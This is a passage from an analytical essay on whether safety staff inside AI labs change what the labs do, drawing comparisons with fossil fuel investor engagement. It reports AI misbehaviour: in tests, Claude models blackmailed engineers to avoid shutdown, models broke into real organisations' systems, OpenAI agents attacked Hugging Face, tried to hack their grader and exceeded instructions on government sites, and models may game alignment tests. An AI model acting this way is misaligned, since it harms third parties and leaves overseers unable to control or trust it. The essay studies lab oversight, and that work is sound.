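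Poor measurement makes insiders more valuable because they can see what outsiders can't, but it also lets a lab look safer without being safer. Better measurement might help less than one would hope. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, but the company still told the public that climate projections were uncertain.

There are far fewer frontier AI labs than major fossil fuel producers, so an agreement between four or five labs would cover much of the frontier. Covering even half of fossil fuel carbon emissions would take 32 companies, based on the 2024 figures in Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. *32 Fossil Fuel Companies Responsible for Half of Global CO2 Emissions* attributes 57 per cent of fossil emissions to state-controlled companies, where private shareholders have little or no say.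 But staff at Western labs have no more influence over Chinese labs than a Californian pension fund has over a Chinese coal company, and a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead within months.

Lack of time is the biggest problem for insiders who work patiently for change. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the United States required belts in new cars in 1968, and in 1984 most Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. The Church of England spent about a decade trying to change oil companies before it gave up. AI labs may make irreversible decisions much sooner than that. For example, a lab that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't recall them.

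Defenders of the labs reply that every bit of warming does harm, whereas AI may become dangerous only past some point, so today's chatbots are fine. Alexander answers that chatbots still shorten the time left to prepare, because they bring money and research into the field. In early 2023 he noted that forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their estimated date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031 within about a year, although he suspected that they had overreacted.

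If the timescale is short, people who already have influence are better placed than people who would need years to gain it. It also matters less whether a promise lasts. A three-year promise does little against climate change, but it might cover most of the dangerous period for AI, although it would be hard to know in advance when that period will be.

Some managers at AI labs openly share their critics' fears. In *Pacing consensus*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. A manager who thinks this way should need less persuading than an oil executive.

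But a willing manager also makes it harder to tell what an insider has achieved. The companies that Climate Action 100+ picked by hand set more ambitious targets, perhaps because they were about to do so anyway. Similarly, a sympathetic lab may grant most of a safety researcher's requests even if she has changed very little. Managers can also share an insider's fear and still put off acting on it. Alexander imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted as soon as climate change became a real threat, and thought OpenAI's 2023 statement on general AI resembled this. He found the promise more believable from OpenAI, though, because a lab might have real reasons to move fast now and slow down later.

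### Cleaning up AI or slowing it down

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander, gives a better explanation of why AI safety researchers and the labs are so close. It divides environmentalists into those who want less economic activity, those who want energy from other sources such as wind and solar, and those who want cleaner fossil fuels. AI safety researchers resemble the third group, who scrub sulphur from coal smoke and stop pipelines from leaking. They share the labs' belief that general AI is the best route to a wonderful future, and their disagreement with the labs is mostly about how hard it will be to make that AI safe. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* argues that more people should take the equivalent of the second group's position and try to cure diseases or extend lives directly, instead of building a general AI to do it.

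What the fossil fuel evidence implies for AI labs depends on whether someone wants safer AI or less of it. Someone who wants each model to be as safe as possible at its level of capability is like an investor who wants cleaner cement. *Climate Risk Engagements* found modest falls in emissions intensity after investors talked to companies, and Hartzmark and Shue found that more expensive capital made dirty companies dirtier. She should conclude that staying inside the labs is worthwhile, and that a boycott by careful people could leave the labs more careless.

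Those findings should not encourage someone who wants slower progress. BP, Shell and Exxon all ended up planning to pump at least as much oil as before, and the clearest case of pressure shrinking an industry was banks refusing to lend to coal. This person should favour withholding scarce labour from the labs, or passing laws. He may even count the first person's success as a loss, because a safer model sells better and helps to pay for the next one. The pension fund study doesn't clearly support either view, since power stations that cut their emissions mostly did so by generating less electricity.

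Complete success could achieve more in AI than in oil, because a well-aligned AI might be harmless, while burning oil releases carbon however carefully a company drills. But partial success may be worth less in AI. Half the carbon does very roughly half the damage, while a superintelligence that people only half control might be as dangerous as one they don't control at all.

Slowing AI development also has drawbacks. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, but that the trade-offs can sometimes weigh against restraint even while serious risk remains.

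### Four predictions for the labs

Requests that require little change from a company should succeed more often than those that require a lot. Climate Action 100+ reports that 91 per cent of the large emitters it follows disclose some board oversight of climate risk. Its October 2025 assessment of 164 companies (Climate Action 100+, 2025) found that 80 per cent had a long-term emissions target and 41 per cent a short-term one, but only 8 per cent had published a credible plan for meeting their targets. Investment is the last thing companies change. In the Transition Pathway Initiative's *TPI Strategic Advisory Committee Reflection*, they scored worst on matching future investment to their climate goals, and did not improve between 2023 and 2024.

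The prediction that costlier requests succeed less often is close to obvious, so the interesting question is how steeply the success rate falls as the cost rises. It should fall less steeply at AI labs than at oil companies because lab staff are scarcer. Observers also have to judge a request's cost before they know whether it succeeded, or they will conclude that every successful request cost little.

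That can be difficult even for safety testing. Alexander estimated that testing might add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a model, but people who worked at labs suggested that complexity, staff and delay would bring it to 1 per cent of training costs. In an exchange on the blog Strange Loop Canon, a critic objected that coordinating with evaluators would slow the whole organisation. The prediction would be wrong if labs agreed to delay releases, or to give much more computing power to safety teams, about as often as they agreed to publish information.

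Pledges at AI labs are also likely to change before conduct does. *Shareholder Activism on Climate Change* (Diaz-Rainey, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) studied 944 climate proposals that shareholders made to 343 American companies between 2009 and 2022. From a year before a proposal to two years after it, the companies' environmental ratings rose by 19 per cent compared with similar companies. Their emissions fell by 1 per cent, which is indistinguishable from no change.

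There is evidence on the other side. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on climate, tracked 151 climate proposals in 2021. *From Commitment to Implementation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that investors withdrew 70 of them in return for promises from the companies. According to *2024 proxy season brings some strong commitments for climate action* (Trellis), companies fully or mostly kept 73 per cent of such promises within three years, but fully or mostly carried out only 61 per cent of the proposals that won a majority vote. Negotiating privately therefore worked at least as well as winning a vote. However, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues found that investors were more likely to withdraw requests for disclosure than requests to change a company's operations, so many of these promises were probably easy to keep.

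A lab would provide evidence against this prediction if it made a change that required a sacrifice before writing a policy to describe it, or if a new pledge led it to alter a release within weeks.

Competition should weaken pledges when it makes them expensive to keep, as high oil prices and impatient shareholders did at BP. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found some evidence to the contrary: rollbacks of net zero targets "remain the exception". But most of those targets are decades away and have cost little so far, whereas a lab's safety pledge can become expensive with its next model. *Climate Risk Engagements* also found that the backlash against environmental investing reduced climate talks most in industries where climate mattered less to profits, which suggests pressure lasts longest where it also serves the business.

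A lab keeping a burdensome promise while a rival overtook it would be strong evidence against this prediction. So would labs weakening their pledges just as often when no rival was close, because something other than competition would then be the cause. Not every revision is a retreat, since a lab may discover that a safeguard does nothing.

Vague promises are hard to test in this way. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building general AI first, typically when that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked who would judge those odds and who would decide which projects qualified. Unless a lab answers such questions in advance, nobody can tell whether it has broken its promise.

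The last prediction is that binding rules will outlast voluntary ones. BP kept its binding climate disclosures and dropped its voluntary cut in output. But disclosure was also far cheaper than pumping less oil, so we can't tell whether BP kept it because it was binding or because it cost less. A fair test has to compare binding and voluntary rules that cost about the same.

How long a binding rule lasts isn't all that matters, because it may last by requiring very little. When the United States first regulated cigarettes in 1966, it required only a one-line health warning on the packet. Tobacco companies had lobbied for this warning in place of a stronger one. The prediction that binding rules will outlast equally costly voluntary promises would be wrong if governments repealed or stopped enforcing costly rules for AI labs while the labs kept voluntary promises that cost them as much.

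## What safety staff have changed through their work inside labs

The clearest change safety staff have made is to how labs train their models. They have also helped write rules that other labs, and then legislators, copied. There is much less evidence that they have secured a lasting share of a lab's computing power, stopped a release or changed a company's position on a law. Premise 2, that insiders change what a lab does and not only what it says, is best supported by cases where the lab gave something up and probably would not have done so without them.

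### Teaching Claude not to blackmail people

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several labs acted as agents inside fictional companies, and some of them, including Claude 4, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude 4's behavior to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. Once the model had tools and a goal, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from internet text, where many of the stories about AI are science fiction.

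The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

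The researchers then tried chats in which the user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice. These chats worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data, though they looked much less like the tests. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This is good news for Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to work on the constitution and worried that a dangerous AI might ignore it.

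Anthropic uses these methods in the models it sells. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on temptations like those in the tests, and the model almost stopped blackmailing people in them. But in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which came later and had the broader training. Anthropic's researchers could have stopped at Sonnet 4.5 if they had only wanted a good score. They kept going because they thought they had reduced the bad behavior without fixing its cause, which is some evidence that they were doing more than making the company look safe.

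The evidence that staff caused this change is unusually direct, because they compared versions of the same model with and without the training. But it doesn't show that Anthropic would otherwise have left the problem alone. The company also had a commercial reason to fix it, since few customers would pay for an agent that might blackmail their managers. And the fix needed little data by the standards of AI training, roughly two million words of advice chats.

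### Misbehaviour outside the tests

Better training did not prevent some serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, from the family that did comparatively well in Kutasov and colleagues' tests. In a separate trial, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. All these models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic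 adds to its released models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its system cards, the safety documents that labs publish with new models. So its safety staff had found these faults before the incidents became public, but the company had not fixed them.

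Safety staff did at least look for further cases. They searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then found the fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The prospect of an outside review thus helped uncover an incident that the first internal search had missed. Staff later extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), gives a less optimistic account of alignment training than *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because some kinds of training carry over to new situations and many don't.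 Staff can't yet reliably predict which will.

Checking for failures is also becoming harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more of its thinking. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research that could help within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't put into words.

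### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

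This weakens the case for premise 2, because safety staff did not create the limit on capabilities, and most of the company is working to remove it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had made a similar distinction between present and future models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for colleagues. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones.

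METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about the danger from AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that this danger was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

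METR saw much more evidence for its related study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it redacted so much of this evidence because the information could accelerate other developers. That is a respectable safety reason, but the redactions also prevent the public from checking the company's work.

Even full access might not show whether a lab is safe. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models to game those tests. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" a lab's safety, because labs don't yet make standardised claims that could be verified.

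### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. If OpenAI had kept this promise, it would have been among the most costly changes that safety staff had won at any lab, because the company couldn't have used the same chips to build products.

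About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it received far less computing power than promised, out of an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One source told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year.

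The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total computing power had tripled every year after that, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1 per cent of the total by mid-2026.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved their team and folded its work into the rest of its research (Goldman, 2024). That summer Altman wrote that OpenAI was keeping its commitment to use at least 20 per cent of its computing power for safety efforts across the whole company. But OpenAI had announced the commitment in 2023 together with the new team, and a company that chooses its own definition of safety work can count a great deal towards it. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used for safety or on what.

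Even a famous chief scientist could not secure the resources the company had publicly promised. The team could not enforce the promise, and its managers had other uses for the chips. But its research had some lasting influence. In its best-known paper, the team studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one, and Anthropic's AI agents worked on the same problem in 2026. Leike moved to Anthropic and co-authored *Teaching Claude Why*.

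John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, took over its alignment research after Leike. He left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Fortune (2024) named seven other safety researchers who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI set up a small "mission alignment" team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026. The company still studies safety and has published unfavorable findings about its own models. Lindsey notes that it reported GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning to be harder to monitor than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

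Safety researchers on Anthropic's alignment team train Claude, the company's main product, design its character and test its behaviour. In the year before December 2025, the Google DeepMind group that studies the insides of models gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering them. The group explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would instead work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and would measure its progress by experiment.

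Lindsey's team did much the same. Research of this kind is more likely to affect a released model, which supports premise 2, but a product team might have done some of it anyway. None of this shows what share of their computing power the three labs give to safety, or whether that share is rising. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether safety teams are keeping pace with the rest of their companies.

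### The rise and fall of the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by the dangerous things they could do and set out the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the central commitment, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the company's original wording, which required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

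OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Part of the credit belongs to an outside group, METR (then called ARC Evals), which had been developing the idea of such policies and advised Anthropic on its policy. But people inside the labs had to turn the idea into tests and procedures and persuade leadership to adopt them.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the third level of protection in its policy for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The protections include classifiers, which are AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that these classifiers made up close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. Safety staff designed the tests that led to the decision and built much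 of the protection, so this is probably the best example of a costly change they helped bring about. The cost is still modest, though, and the protections let the company release the model.

Anthropic was less willing to accept a rule that might hold it back. The 2024 version of the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without them. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It never announced a pause under the policy.

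In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) calls it "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists the safeguards Anthropic wants from every developer separately from its own plans, under the heading "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety". In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still makes a weaker promise to hold back, mainly for cases where it is clearly ahead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

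Anthropic's main reason was competition. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. A board member objected to the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The company also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

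In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic. He objected that under the new policy Anthropic no longer committed to slowing down or stopping unilaterally, even if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply.

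Calvin is right about what the company gave up. The original pledge mattered most in a race, because a lab that is far ahead can pause without losing much. Anthropic's defenders may be right that nobody benefits if the most careful lab stops and the others carry on, but the same argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and already had strong rivals. People who joined the company or defended it to others because of the pledge relied on something that managers could remove.

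Not all safety-minded staff opposed the removal. Holden Karnofsky, who had spent years funding work on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, publicly argued for the new version. He may have learned from experience that the old policy didn't work, or the company may have changed how he saw the problem. The public record doesn't show which. In either case, having more safety staff doesn't always lead to stricter rules.

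In return, the new policy offers more disclosure. It requires regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review, and METR's criticisms show that these reviews can be severe. The August risk report also revealed several embarrassing failures. Those Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* include training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and letting unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Few companies would volunteer such things. Still, Anthropic gave up a promise that might have made it lose the lead, and replaced it with reports that take staff time and cause some embarrassment. BP did something similar when it kept its climate disclosures but dropped its planned cut in oil output.

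The new policy also includes a roadmap of safety goals. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that would match everything participants in Anthropic's bug bounty could find. The method had to work on the company's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is useful work, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and missing the goal would not have delayed any model.

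By July the policy had reached version 3.4. Frequent revision is reasonable when the science is changing this fast, but it makes the policy a poor constraint on the people who revise it. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some training after the summer's incidents, as Cotra notes, months after the pledge to pause was dropped.

### Delayed releases

Holding back a finished model costs a lab revenue and gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after what it described as six months of work to make it safer. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 and delayed the wider release of Mythos in 2026. Amodei lists the Mythos delay among steps from the past year that he considers good for safety and very costly to the company.

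There is no public evidence that safety staff changed the outcome in any of these cases. Executives make such decisions in private and may have several reasons. A lab short of chips, for example, might struggle to serve a large new model to everyone who wanted it. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic was forced to act by other legitimate considerations, including some that were not obvious to the public.

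There is better evidence of a case in which safety staff failed to slow a release. In 2024, people at OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before testers knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company did run the tests, but a bad result would probably have been unwelcome that week.

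If staff privately persuaded a lab to delay a release, there might be no public record of it, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that they never succeed. But without public evidence, someone who takes a lab job to influence releases is relying on private assurances that it can be done.

### State laws on AI safety

The scaling policies had their widest effect through legislation. GovAI notes that they became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Lab staff had shown that a company could write down its danger thresholds and safeguards and still do business, which probably made it easier for legislators to require the same of everyone.

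OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed one such bill, California's SB 1047. The bill, introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks, and that the bill could drive companies out of California.

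Anthropic at first asked for large changes to the bill, including barring the state from penalising a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators adopted many of its proposals. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, although he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires less. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill about three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI did not, and had urged Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 and argued for a stronger version when this was politically dangerous for the company. Anthropic probably gave up little directly by supporting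 the bill, since it already did most of what the law requires and its competitors now have to do it too.

There is little evidence that ordinary safety staff caused the labs to take any of these positions. More than a hundred current and former lab employees signed a letter supporting SB 1047, but OpenAI continued to oppose the bill. Anthropic became more favourable to it after legislators amended it in the way the company wanted, so staff pressure isn't needed to explain the change. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company, and they control its policy, so they are the insiders most likely to have influenced its position.

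Anthropic's later record is mixed. Calvin complains that its separate "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. SB 53 requires companies to follow the framework they publish under the law, so a company that keeps its stricter promises in another document can break them with less legal risk. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in 2026. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

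Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the break-ins by its models resulted from the configuration mistake and were not a sign of "misaligned goals". It later backed away from that account. In its published analysis, the company blamed the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as the security failure. Safety research may have led Anthropic to correct what it told legislators, but outside critics were also complaining, and the company has not said who changed its mind.

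## What staff have changed by protesting or leaving

The most powerful staff protest at any AI lab supported a chief executive whom the board had just dismissed. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within three days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed too. Altman was back within a week, and only one of the four kept a board seat.

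Hirschman's theory explains why the threat worked. Almost all the staff were ready to leave, they had somewhere to go, and the directors could stop them by giving in. Staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

A smaller group would have had far less leverage. If a lab's pace grows with the square root of its research labour, the assumption behind the four-hour estimate for an ordinary hire, losing a tenth of its researchers would slow it by only about 5 per cent. Losing 95 per cent would slow it by 78 per cent, and in practice the lab would probably collapse.

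The staff showed that the board, the main check on OpenAI's managers, couldn't use its strongest power, dismissal, against a popular chief executive. They were not opposing safety as such. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days that week, wrote that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm's review later reached the same conclusion. The staff's departure would not have slowed AI much, because they planned to keep building it at Microsoft.

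Threatening to leave is harder for employees who want a lab to slow down, because joining a rival speeds that rival up and leaving the industry means giving up much of their pay.

### The departures of 2024

The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 were too few to threaten its survival, but their departures embarrassed the company. Eleven days after Jan Leike complained publicly that May, OpenAI set up a board committee on safety and security, with Altman as a member. In September Altman left the committee, and OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release. After press reports about departing staff, the company also dropped agreements that had stopped former employees from criticising it.

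On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism and to support a culture of openness. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and for protection for people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

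The clearest gain is California's SB 53, which protects lab staff who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Legislators protect whistleblowers in many industries, so they might have passed these protections without pressure from lab staff. But the "Right to Warn" letter was good evidence that staff wanted protection and that some were afraid to sign their names.

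These changes cost the labs little and did not visibly slow them down. They mainly made it safer for the next person to protest.

### February and July 2026

More researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. In *AI safety shake-up*, Barrett (2026) reported that people responsible for safeguards at the leading labs had quit within a week. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that the world was in peril from several crises at once. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Their complaints had little in common, and they made no shared demand that a manager could accept or refuse. Neither company visibly changed course, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause that same month.

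The next protest was much larger and much milder. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 names, and by September more than 1,300 people had signed.

The signers asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They used "automated AI development" to mean AI doing the research that produces better AI. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, because each company is under pressure not to do so alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or ask their employers for anything.

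The signatories did not threaten to leave, either. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Labs gave up nothing by signing it, and it was more a joint appeal by the industry than a revolt against managers.

The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. A manager who would slow down if rivals did the same needs to know that the rivals feel the same way, and the signatures gave some evidence of this. They also showed that staff could speak much more freely than in 2024, although signing a statement is easier when the chief executive supports it.

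### Training pauses after the break-ins

Both companies paused some training that summer, but security incidents explain the pauses better than the staff statement does. In the worst incident, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the system that graded their work.

OpenAI paused training in July after the attack became public, and in August it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. By the start of September, Anthropic had also paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, after Claude models took unauthorised actions online. Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause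 if it followed its own safety rules.

OpenAI paused again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one case, the agents found developer keys for government data. In another, they went beyond their instructions by taking public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posting it elsewhere.

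Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributed the first pauses partly to growing concern among staff and the July statement. That is plausible, since worried researchers may have argued for longer or broader pauses. But a company has strong legal and practical reasons to pause training that produces agents that hack other businesses, whether or not its staff sign a statement.

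The pauses also did not stop OpenAI from starting to train a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It began on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist had signed the statement. Reporters learned of the training on 8 September, at a briefing about a mathematical breakthrough by one of OpenAI's models.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

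Coxon's departure drew attention to the danger from AI. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time, Nolan reported, two senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour.

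Five days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
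2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and noted that Anthropic rents a lot of data centre capacity from Musk. Parekh (2026) recalled in *AI* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

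### Whether the evaluators got in

Anthropic had partly kept its promise by mid-October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and desks. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

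This kind of access matters because outsiders used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but its reasoning is sound.

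OpenAI took longer and offered less, signing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

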